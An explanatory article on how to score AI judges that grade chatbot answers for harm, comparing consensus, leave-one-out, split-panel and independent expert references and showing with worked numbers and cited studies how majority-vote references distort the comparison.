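# Scoring AI judgements against a held-out expert reference

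## What is compared, and with what

An AI judge is a language model that grades or labels text, work that people used to do by hand. Developers use AI judges to check chatbot answers for harm because a model grades faster and more cheaply than a clinician does. To find out how good those grades are before relying on them, people usually grade some of the same answers and compare the results. The set of labels treated as correct in this comparison is called the reference. A held-out expert reference comes from experts whose own performance is not being tested, and its labels are withheld from the AI judge and the people who tune it until the comparison.

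Suppose a team wants to know how much harm six of a chatbot's answers about medicines could do to someone who followed them. Three annotators, A, B and C, grade each answer as none, mild, moderate or severe. An AI judge does the same, and so does a panel of clinical pharmacists, who settle on one grade per answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of AI medical advice, defines such levels using harm classes from the World Health Organization (WHO). Mild harm means symptoms that need at most minor treatment. Moderate harm needs more than minor treatment, lengthens a hospital stay or leaves long-term damage. Severe harm calls for a life-saving or other major intervention. In this example, severe harm also includes death, which is a separate level in the WHO classes. The grades below are invented.

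| Answer | A | B | C | Majority of A, B, C | AI judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | mild | mild | none | mild | mild | mild |
| 3 | mild | mild | moderate | mild | moderate | moderate |
| 4 | moderate | severe | moderate | moderate | severe | severe |
| 5 | severe | severe | severe | severe | severe | severe |
| 6 | none | mild | none | none | moderate | mild |

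The graders' ranking depends on whose grades count as correct, even though no one's grades change. If the majority of A, B and C counts as correct, A gets six out of six, B and C get four each, and the AI judge comes last with three. If the panel counts as correct, the AI judge and B get five each, while A and C get three each. Six answers are far too few to conclude anything about a real model, but the same reversal can happen with six hundred.

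The example has three parties. The AI judge is the model whose grades are being evaluated. The comparison group, here A, B and C, consists of the people whose performance is compared with the model's. The reference panel produces the labels that count as correct and is not scored. When the majority of A, B and C supplies the correct answers, the comparison group is also the reference panel, so each annotator is scored partly against their own vote, whereas the AI judge has no vote.

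Many published studies have only the two parties. The validation of VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide, comes close to the example. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations and had three clinicians, from a pool of six, rate each one on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The clinicians rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. A language model, acting as the AI judge, applied the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus.

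Bentley and colleagues claim close alignment between the model and the clinicians, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim. The model's 0.81 is higher than the clinicians' 0.77, but that doesn't show that the model grades better. The 0.77 comes from comparing single clinicians with one another, whereas the 0.81 comes from comparing the model with the clinicians' majority rating, which excludes dissenting votes. The study also uses the doctoral-level psychologist's rating alone as a second reference, but the psychologist was one of the three raters. The study therefore has no reference from outside the group against which to check both the clinicians and the model.

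The reference is commonly a consensus of human annotators. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) takes the majority vote of three crowd workers as the ground truth for harmful election posts. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations with adolescents about mental health, uses the rating that at least two of three clinicians chose. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) scores three AI judges against a human consensus and ranks Gemini ahead of Qwen and Kimi. Comparison with a consensus can show which of several models follows the annotators most closely, but not whether a model is better than the annotators.

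Medical-device studies traditionally describe the roles separately. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator, on software that marks suspicious spots in radiology images lists the clinicians who read the images and the process for defining the truth as separate items in a study plan. It also recommends that the developer set the rules for scoring a reader against the truth before the evaluation starts.

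### Consensus, agreement and luck

A consensus label is the grade that most of the annotators gave, or the average of their grades if the scale allows it. In the table, answer 3 has the consensus label "mild" because A and B chose it, and the label doesn't show that C chose "moderate". How much disagreement a majority label hides depends on how often the annotators split. The VERA-MH clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. All three differed on the remaining rating, where the psychologist's view took precedence. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.55. The paper attributes this to real differences of clinical judgement about when a criterion applies, which a majority label would hide.

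Pairwise agreement is how often two individual graders give the same item the same label. In the table, A and B agree on four answers out of six, A and C also on four, and B and C on two. That makes 10 matches out of 18, or 56%. The AI judge matches A on three answers, B on four and C on three, which is also 10 out of 18. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, makes this kind of comparison. Six annotators judged whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two annotators per response. The AI judge agreed with them in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons. After correcting for chance agreement, it was about as consistent with the annotators as they were with one another. These two results can be compared directly because both match one grader against another, but they don't show whether any of the graders is right.

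An expert reference is a set of grades from a panel. A grader's score is the share of items on which the grader matches the reference. The pharmacists graded answer 3 as moderate, so C and the AI judge are right about it, and A and B are wrong even though they are the majority.

All of these are raw percentages, which overstate how well graders agree when one label dominates. Suppose two people grade 100 answers, and each labels 90 of them "none" and 10 "severe". If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers. Suppose they in fact agree on 90. Chance-corrected agreement counts only the agreement beyond those 82. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two graders, divides the 8 extra agreements by the 18 that were possible, which gives 0.44.

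Krippendorff's alpha gives nearly the same result but is calculated from disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, write it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from the label distribution. With 10 disagreements observed and about 18 expected, alpha is again roughly 0.44. Alpha also works with three or more graders and with missing grades, and on an ordered scale it can count "none" against "severe" as a larger disagreement than "none" against "mild".

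Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. When Nakamura and colleagues labelled 100 texts from a study of commercial issues, they agreed with one another 90.0% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.372. They note that with so few texts and so few positive labels, changing one label can move alpha substantially, so the low figure is uncertain. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, compares an AI judge's verdicts on harm with those of two experts and with the experts' consensus. Agreement ranges from 77.9% to 86.8%, and kappa from 0.327 to 0.387. The paper describes the alignment as strong, but the customary scale for kappa classes those values as only "fair".

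### Two senses of "held out"

The people who make a held-out reference must not be among those whose performance it measures. The labels must also stay hidden from the AI judge, the judge's developers and the comparison group until the grading is over.

A study can meet one condition and fail the other. Even if the VERA-MH clinicians had kept their ratings secret, there would still have been no separate reference panel. An outside panel loses its value as a test if developers adjust the AI judge's instructions until the judge's grades match the panel's. *SAFE-Teen* describes trying four ways of prompting its AI judge on the same eight clinician-reviewed conversations. That is ordinary development work, but conversations used to choose a prompt can't then give an unbiased estimate of how well the prompt performs.

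Even a few labels in a prompt can change a model's result. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put four example items with their majority labels into the prompts of several models. On a collection of machine-written summaries that experts had rated, two models passed their test with the examples and none passed without them. They attribute this to the examples bringing the spread of the models' scores closer to that of the humans' scores. They also warn that some models may have been trained on the public datasets, a leak that can happen without anyone in the study causing it. Similarly, the FDA guidance recommends that test cases be independent of those used to develop the device, and that readers train on cases outside the test set.

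Some papers use "held-out" more loosely. Nakamura and colleagues score the models against one of their three coders, whom they set aside and call the held-out human. That coder still belongs to the comparison group and moves to the other side of the comparison when the next coder is set aside.

A held-out reference can combine the judgements of several experts. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, three physicians per case rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. When the benchmark grades the harm in a model's recommendations, a recommendation counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise drops a level. The combined grade is an aggregate, like a crowd's majority vote. It can serve as a held-out reference as long as none of those physicians is among the people compared and the labels stay hidden. Independence doesn't make the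 grade correct, however. When two clinicians differ, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* keeps the more severe label, so a split between moderate and severe would count as severe there but moderate in *First, do NOHARM*.

### Three questions

The design a study needs depends on whether it is testing if the AI judge reproduces what annotators say, can replace one of them, or is right more often than they are. The same six answers give a different result for each of these questions.

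If the goal is to reproduce the annotators' labels, it is enough to compare the model's labels with theirs, and a consensus label is a proper reference. The AI judge in the example matches the consensus label on three of six answers. The other three are not necessarily the model's errors. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch has three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the instructions allow both readings. An agreement figure doesn't show which explanation applies. It is also hard to know whether a given score is good. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) observe in *ALTRA-TEST* that individual annotators also fall short of full agreement with the majority label, by an amount that varies from task to task.

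Deciding whether a model can replace human annotators requires a leave-one-out comparison. Calderon and colleagues leave out one annotator at a time and measure, on every item, how well that person and the model each match the remaining annotators. A statistical test then determines which annotators the model does at least as well as, with an allowance for the model being cheaper. Replacement is justified if the model passes for at least half of them. In the table, A matches B and C in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the AI judge matches them in 7. B matches A and C in 6, and so does the AI judge. C matches A and B in 6, and the AI judge matches them in 7. Six answers are too few to establish statistical significance, but on these counts the AI judge would make an ordinary fourth annotator.

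Omar and colleagues use a different test of whether a model can replace a human labeller. They swap one human label per item for the model's label and check that the panel's alpha falls by no more than a set margin. Their test works even when different people label different items.

Neither procedure can show that the model is right more often than the annotators, because both use the annotators' answers to define what is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the score is a count of matches, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect result on their measure of advantage. On answers 3 and 4, the AI judge is right to agree with the pharmacists rather than the majority, but this does not raise its score.

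Measuring whether the model or the people are right more often requires answers from someone outside the comparison group. Calderon and colleagues treat this as a separate case, scoring both the model and the people against a known correct label. They drop the allowance for cost because the aim is no longer to save money. They also describe a similar design for a single expert, which compares how well the model and a group of non-experts match the expert's labels. They warn that a model can look good in this design only because the non-experts are weak.

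They also show why an average can mislead. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human mean of 60 but loses to two of the three humans. The example has a milder case of this, where the AI judge's five correct grades against the panel beat the annotators' average of 3.7 but only tie annotator B.

When annotators are reliable, a replacement test can substitute for a test of correctness. Omar and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, such as aeroplanes and cats, for which correct labels exist. Human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the replacement test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Harm grades, however, have no correct labels to check against, and if the annotators and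 the model share a bias, a test built on the annotators' labels cannot detect it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to every test of this kind.

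## How consensus labels distort the comparison

A consensus label can make an AI judge look worse or better than the annotators, depending on which human score researchers compare it with. A simple case shows how large both errors can be. Three annotators label chatbot answers as harmful or not harmful, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Their majority vote is the consensus label. An AI judge labels the same answers and makes mistakes independently of the annotators, but it has no vote.

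### The advantage of having a vote

Annotator A differs from the consensus only when B and C both choose the other label. This happens when A is right and B and C are wrong, with probability p(1 − p)², or when A is wrong and B and C are right, with probability (1 − p)p². These add up to p(1 − p), so A agrees with the consensus with probability 1 − p(1 − p). If each annotator is right 80% of the time, A agrees with the consensus 84% of the time.

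The majority is right when all three annotators are right, with probability p³, or when exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is p²(3 − 2p), which is 89.6% at p = 0.8. An AI judge matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong, since there are only two labels. A judge that is right 80% of the time, just like each annotator, therefore scores 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%, which is about ten points lower than the annotators score.

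Out of 1,000 answers, A gets 200 wrong. On 72 of those, at least one other annotator makes the same mistake, so the majority is wrong and A's mistake counts as correct. B and C outvote A on 32 answers that A got right, so A gains 40 answers overall. The judge also gets 200 wrong, but only about 21 of its mistakes match a wrong majority, and about 83 of its correct answers count as wrong.

The judge would need an accuracy of about 92.9% to match the annotators' score of 84%. Any judge with an accuracy between 80% and 92.9% is more accurate than the annotators but scores lower.

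A's whole advantage over the judge comes from the answers on which B and C disagree. A's vote decides the majority on those answers, so A always matches it, but the judge disagrees with A on 32% of them. Where B and C agree, A and the judge match them equally often. Since B and C disagree on 32% of all answers, A's advantage is the square of the rate at which two annotators disagree, 0.32 × 0.32, or 10.2 percentage points.

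This advantage is largest when the annotators are least reliable. Three people tossing coins would each score 75% against their own majority, whereas a judge tossing a coin would score 50%. Three annotators who are right 90% of the time gain only 3.2 points over an equally accurate judge. Adding annotators shrinks the advantage because each vote has less weight, but with five annotators who are right 80% of the time it is still 4.9 points.

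An independent reference gives an annotator and an AI judge the same score if they are equally accurate. Suppose a reference panel's labels are right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. An annotator with 80% accuracy then scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, and so does a judge with 80% accuracy. The panel's mistakes make both scores slightly too low, by the same amount. Leaving each annotator's own vote out of the reference also removes the annotators' advantage.

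The table gives the expected score of an annotator and of four AI judges against each kind of reference.

| Grader and true accuracy | Majority of three annotators | One other annotator | Independent reference, 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator, 80% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| AI judge, 72.7% | 68.0% | 63.6% | 70.5% |
| AI judge, 80% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| AI judge, 92.9% | 84.0% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
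| AI judge, 100% | 89.6% | 80.0% | 95.0% |

### The opposite error

Many papers, including the VERA-MH study, report the AI judge's agreement with the majority alongside pairwise agreement among the annotators. This compares figures from two different columns of the table and makes the judge look better than it should.

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68% of answers. An equally accurate judge agrees with the majority vote on 73.8% of answers, so it looks almost six points better than the annotators. A judge that is right only 72.7% of the time agrees with the majority on 68% of answers, so it appears to equal annotators who are right 80% of the time. This happens because the majority vote removes some individual mistakes from the judge's reference, while the human figure still includes the mistakes of both annotators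 in each pair.

Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from such a comparison in *RouterWorld*, a benchmark for software that chooses which language model should answer a user's question. The AI judge, a Claude model, marks each answer correct or incorrect. To validate it, six experts labelled answers from a sample of 150 without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the experts' majority on 92.0% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.835. Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two graders, was also 0.835 among the experts. Li and colleagues conclude from this match that the judge "operates at human-level reliability".

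Their appendix gives the figures for a like-for-like comparison. Pairs of experts agreed on 95.0% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.892. The judge agreed with individual experts on 87.0% to 96.6% of answers, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.93. Its averages were 92.5% and 0.84, so it agreed with the experts somewhat less than they agreed with one another.

That gap is small, and missing labels make it uncertain. The experts skipped answers they couldn't judge with confidence, so each labelled only 86 to 100 of the 150. On average an answer received fewer than four labels, and the pairwise figures cover the answers that experts found clear enough to label. This selection may explain why the judge did no better against the majority than against individual experts, contrary to what the simple case predicts. The experts could also see the correct answer, which made their task much less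 open to dispute than grading harm.

Consensus labels inflate a judge's score much more when annotators disagree more. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and an AI judge graded 168 images. Kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of annotators and ranged from 0.532 to 0.581 between the judge and each annotator. Against the majority of the four, the judge's kappa was 0.729, which the paper describes as "higher than any human pair". The pairwise figures support the more modest claim that the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

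The paper also correlates each annotator's grades with the mean of the other three, which removes the annotator's own vote. Those correlations range from 0.587 to 0.657, compared with 0.698 for the judge. The judge still has a small advantage because its target is the mean of all four annotators, which is less noisy than a mean of three.

A mismatched comparison can still rank the judge and the annotators correctly. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. The AI judge matched the annotators' majority 72.0% of the time, which the paper calls "substantially above the human pairwise baseline". With that much disagreement, another annotator from the same pool would match the majority of even a very large panel at most about 67% of the time. The mismatch could therefore account for at most about 11 points of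 the 16-point gap. The paper's leave-one-out check also favours the judge, which matched the remaining annotators at least as often as the excluded person did in 84.1% of comparisons.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, show that the items on which people disagree can create an illusion of parity. One of their datasets consists of pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Over the whole dataset, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority and the majority of a Claude model's repeated answers. The results look very different once the pairs are separated by how much people agreed:

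| Sentence pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha, model against human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Less than 80% agreement (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The human score in the second row is perfect by definition, because the row includes only pairs on which all five people agreed. The model labelled 11% of those pairs differently, a weakness that was not visible in the overall alpha.

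Elangovan and colleagues reproduce the effect with a program that assigns labels at random. When two people disagree about an item, a third label matches either one of them or neither, so it agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. A dataset with many disputed items can therefore make even random labels look comparable to human ones.

### A perfect judge and a shared misconception

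An AI judge that is never wrong scores only 89.6% against the majority of three annotators, because it differs from the majority whenever the majority is wrong. It still scores higher than the annotators, who get 84%, but it appears to be wrong on about one answer in ten. If developers tuned it to raise its score, they would teach it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, calculate the effect for noisier raters, who correctly label 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. A classifier that is right 99% of the time scores 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five. With much more reliable raters, whose kappa is 0.82, it still scores only 94% against a single rater. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also distinguishes agreement with aggregated labels from accuracy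 against the unobserved true label, and notes that many benchmarks have confused the two.

A consensus can put two models in the wrong order even when neither contributed to it. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which one classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. Much of the better classifier's lead comes from items on which raters are split 54% to 46%. A majority vote of three raters is right on those items only 56% of the time, so the better classifier gets little credit for them. It scores 63.1% against the majority vote, just below the worse classifier's 63.3%. The reversal is tiny and the example is artificial.

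These calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Annotators who share a misconception cause a more serious problem. Suppose 10% of the sample consists of chatbot answers that tell people who have taken a paracetamol overdose to wait and see whether they feel ill. All three annotators label these answers harmless because they don't know that liver damage can develop while a person still feels well. On the remaining 90%, the annotators are right 80% of the time, as before.

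| Grader | True accuracy | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator | 72% | 85.6% |
| Perfect AI judge | 100% | 80.6% |
| AI judge with the same misconception, otherwise perfect | 90% | 90.6% |

The misconception lowers the annotators' accuracy from 80% to 72% but raises their score from 84% to 85.6%, because they always agree on the answers they all get wrong. The perfect judge now scores five points below them, and a judge that shares their mistake scores highest. In this example, a perfect judge scores below the annotators once the shared misconception affects more than about 5% of the answers.

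Recruiting more annotators with the same misconception wouldn't solve the problem, because voting only cancels mistakes that differ from person to person. An independent expert reference would solve it only if the experts didn't share the misconception.

The score alone does not show whether the labels have distorted it. In another example from Resnick and colleagues, the human labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so does a classifier that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and adds as many of its own. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about how the classifier's mistakes relate to the raters', and Resnick and colleagues argue that assuming they are unrelated is generally unsafe.

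Averaging the annotators' grades doesn't help either. Calderon and colleagues prove that when their test scores numerical grades by root mean squared error, the best possible judge is one that predicts the annotators' mean. If all the annotators grade a type of harm too leniently, the judge has to be too lenient as well to get the best score.

### The effect on fourteen real tasks

In practice, mistakes are neither independent nor spread evenly over the items. Nakamura and colleagues measured what happens to agreement when a majority vote replaces individual human labels. They took 14 text-classification tasks from published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Every task was a yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts separately, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language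 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, followed the same written instructions.

They also recruited 165 crowd coders and assigned each to one task, with 20 texts to label. Half of the texts were those the models agreed on most, and the other half were those they agreed on least.

Their main comparison is like for like, because it compares individual models with individual students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd coders agreed with the students considerably less than the models did, so a consensus of crowd workers may be a poor substitute for a consensus of careful coders.

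The students weren't specialists in most of the subjects, and they had no training or practice round. The researchers reconstructed most of the instructions from the published articles, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. To check their results, they repeated the exercise with the detailed instructions from three other projects. In one of these, on party manifestos, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 among themselves, and the two strongest models reached about 0.44 with them.

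The researchers then kept the texts and the models' labels fixed but scored each model against the three students' majority label, which raised alpha by 0.08 on average. If a paper compared that higher figure with the students' pairwise alpha, a model with an original alpha of 0.55 on the first seven tasks would appear to outperform the students, whose alpha was 0.61.

Aggregating the models' labels had nearly the same effect as aggregating human labels. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models' majority vote with individual students, alpha was 0.07 higher than for the average single model. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a vote of three models generally agreed more closely with the crowd workers' consensus than a single model did, though a vote of five agreed slightly less than a vote of three.

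The increase of 0.08 is smaller than the increase of about 0.12 that the simple case would predict. That prediction uses the students' average alpha of about 0.45 across all 14 tasks, and assumes equally accurate models, independent mistakes and equal numbers of yes and no labels. A likely reason for the smaller increase is that the same texts are hard for everyone. If a text divides people almost evenly, a vote of three is close to a coin toss and makes the reference little better than one person's label.

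The study provides direct evidence that disagreements cluster on the same texts. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Five political scientists also labelled 20 texts each, two on one task and three on another. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% on texts where the models were most divided.

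Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. In one task, students judged whether foreign-policy advice to US presidents dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. When Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Under the original instructions, a majority vote would have marked some labels as errors when the rules had left the question open. Nakamura and colleagues therefore warn that higher agreement with a majority doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, since the majority can outvote an equally defensible minority reading.

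## Choosing the reference

A team can take its reference from the annotators it is testing, from other people, or from facts that don't depend on anyone's labels. A reference that is more independent of the comparison group removes more of the distortion, but it usually costs more and limits the questions the team can ask. The options below run from the least independent to the most.

### References made from annotators' labels

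A majority vote that includes the annotators under test needs no labels beyond those they have already given. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) used aggregated labels of this kind to compare 11 language models on 20 datasets. They estimated an "upper bound" on how well a model could do from the agreement between single raters and the aggregate of all the raters (typically three). Each rater's own vote counted towards the aggregate, and even three people tossing coins would have a kappa of 0.5 against their own majority. The bound for one set of chatbot conversations was only 0.58. Models can also exceed the bound. GPT-4o's ratings of recipes had a correlation of 0.78 with the aggregate, above the bound of 0.65. The models' scores can still be compared with each other, because no model had a vote.

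Majority labels can also be inconsistent, because different people usually label different items in large datasets. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that the same phrase can count as hate speech in one post and as acceptable in another only because different annotators voted. An AI judge that treats the two posts alike is marked wrong on one of them.

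Leave-one-out comparison removes an annotator's own vote from the reference used to score them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, used it to choose an AI judge for a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. For each of 1,752 pairs of chatbot responses, four crowd workers chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers set one worker's choice aside, took the most common choice among the other three as correct, and checked whether the omitted worker and the AI judge each matched it. They repeated this for each of the four workers and averaged the results.

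Suppose three workers prefer the first response and one prefers the second. Each of the three matches the majority of the other workers, but the fourth doesn't, so the workers score three out of four. An AI judge that prefers the first response scores four out of four, and one that prefers the second scores zero.

The workers averaged 67.0%. The best single method, a Llama model that could consult a human-written response to the same instruction, averaged 67.9%. That lead is about as large as the sampling error expected with 1,752 pairs. A composite method, which used the best of three methods for each of 11 task categories, averaged 69.4%. However, Lyu and colleagues chose the best methods using the same pairs on which they scored the composite, so some of its lead is luck. Measuring how much would require new pairs.

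Leave-one-out is fair on average but not on every item. If the workers split two against two, the majority of the remaining three always disagrees with the omitted worker. All four workers then score zero, while an AI judge that picks either side scores two out of four. The workers make up for this on items where all four agree, because there they always get full marks. A team that reports leave-one-out scores separately for items on which the workers disagreed will therefore make the AI judge look better than it is.

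The method needs at least three labels per item, and using four avoids many ties. In the HREF study each choice took about three minutes and the workers earned $16 an hour, so the 7,008 choices would have cost roughly $5,600. These labels can show whether the AI judge predicts the other annotators as well as one more annotator would, but they don't protect against a misconception that the annotators share. In the earlier example, every annotator wrongly labelled the answers about paracetamol overdose, which made up 10% of the sample, as harmless. An AI judge that makes as many ordinary mistakes as each annotator but gets the overdose answers right would be right on 82% of all answers, compared with 72% for each annotator. But if one of four such annotators is held out and the majority of the other three is used as the reference, the judge scores 66.4% and the held-out annotator 76.4%.

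A split panel divides the annotators into two groups. One group sets the reference, and both the other group and the model are scored against it. Several years before AI judges existed, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) used this design in *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They trained a simple classifier on crowd workers' labels and wanted to know how many crowd workers it could replace. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments. They then split each comment's labels at random, using ten as the reference and between one and ten of the others as a prediction to compare with the classifier's, and repeated the procedure 25 times.

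Their main measure was the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment. One worker scored 88.5%, three workers 95.5%, five 97.1% and ten 98.5%. The classifier scored 97.2%, about the same as five workers. On a second measure, the correlation with the share of the truth group who saw an attack, the classifier fell between three workers and five. Wulczyn and colleagues made the more cautious claim, that it was as good as three. The single worker scored low partly because one worker could only answer yes or no, while the classifier gave a graded score.

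A truth group of ten is a steadier reference than the two or three people who remain in most leave-one-out comparisons, and the result is easy to interpret, but the method required 160,000 labels. Both groups and the labels that trained the classifier came from the same pool of crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may have understood "personal attack" differently from the Wikipedia community, and they ask "who defines the truth for the property in question?" Splitting a panel doesn't settle this, because both halves share the pool's errors.

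### References from outside the comparison group

With a separate expert panel, the team can test whether the AI judge or the comparison group is right more often. But the team has to recruit two sets of people, and where experts are scarce, each one who joins the panel is one fewer to compare with the model. The panel must also know more about the harm in question than the comparison group does, or there is little benefit in keeping the two separate.

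A model may score differently against experts than against non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on tasks with graded scales, all the models they tested correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up. The expert and non-expert ratings largely came from different datasets, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, a medical AI judge's score against lay annotators may not hold against clinicians.

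Some harms leave records that the team can check later. If a user followed a chatbot's advice and went to hospital, the admission doesn't depend on how any annotator read the advice. Such a reference takes time, requires access to the records and comes too late for the people harmed. It is also incomplete. Wulczyn and colleagues checked how often a personal attack on Wikipedia led to a warning or a block within seven days. After allowing for their classifier's false alarms, they estimated that only 17.9% of attacks did. If a team used those sanctions as the reference, more than four in five of the attacks that a perfect detector flagged would be counted as false alarms.

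The sanctions also depended on the user's history. Moderators were more likely to block someone after a new attack if they had blocked that person before. Medical outcomes also depend on more than the advice being graded. Someone who waits at home after an overdose may survive because they took fewer tablets than they thought, and their survival doesn't make the advice to wait safe. Outcomes are much more useful for checking whether severe grades predict harm across many cases than for deciding the correct grade of one answer.

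The evaluator can also plant errors. A pharmacist could take a sound answer about paracetamol and change the maximum daily dose from four grams to fourteen. An AI judge that grades the altered answer "none" is wrong, whatever the annotators think. Planting errors takes little work and shows whether a grader catches a given kind of mistake. Someone still has to judge the consequences to decide whether the altered answer is moderate or severe. Planted errors also don't show how often the grader raises false alarms, unless someone has checked that the unaltered answers are sound.

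Invented errors also tend to be easier to spot than real ones. Both crowd studies screened workers using questions with known answers, but passing was a poor guide to performance on harder items. The Wikipedia workers had to get 70% of their test questions right, which excluded only the worst 2% or so, and their labels had an alpha of 0.45. Lyu and colleagues accepted only people who got at least nine out of ten easy pairs right, yet on the real pairs these people agreed with the majority of their fellow workers only 67% of the time. An AI judge could likewise catch every overdose planted in the test answers and still miss an answer that leaves out a necessary warning.

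### Whether harm has a correct grade

A planted error has a right answer because someone put it there. For ordinary answers, using the references above means assuming that one grade is correct and that the right people can find it. Critics dispute both assumptions, arguing that a harm may have several defensible grades and that experts may lack the authority to grade harm that other people suffer.

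Davani and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators' backgrounds changed the labels. In one, feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In the other, graduate students labelled gang-related tweets differently from people in the communities the tweets discussed. Activists and members of those communities are a small minority on a general crowd-work platform, so a majority vote removes their views.

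In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harm to disabled people. They ran 175 prompts through three language models and had annotators with lived experience of disability label the 525 responses as harmful or safe, two per response. Some harms were physical, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Others were subtler. A person with agoraphobia who asked what could go wrong outdoors might get an exhaustive list, which would answer the question but feed their fear.

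The annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters (kappa 0.18). Each of these kappas is based on only about 30 responses, so their exact values mean little. Kim and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects a real dispute among disabled people, since the same instructions produced agreement on clear-cut cases.

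Four annotators also rated how harmful each prompt was, from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and each annotator's highest-rated categories matched that person's own disability. Yet they ranked the categories in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. A panel like this could give a fairly stable ranking of kinds of harm, but the absolute grades would depend on who sat on it.

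A fifth rater, an expert in testing AI systems for failures but without lived experience of disability, settled the 143 responses on which the two annotators disagreed. Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the harm. The overall figures don't establish this. The rater called 57 of the 143 responses (40%) harmful, each of which one of the original annotators had called safe. But if the report is right, sending disputes to a technical expert would remove the subtle harms that the annotators were there to find.

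Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer human labels for their quality alone, because recent models agreed with careful human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. If a model and a person disagree, the person isn't right by default. But the study didn't compare models with trained experts, and agreement can't settle a question of fact, such as whether an overdose damages the liver.

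### When several grades are reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a reference with one label per item can select the wrong AI judge when several labels are reasonable. The revised version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items with several reasonable labels.

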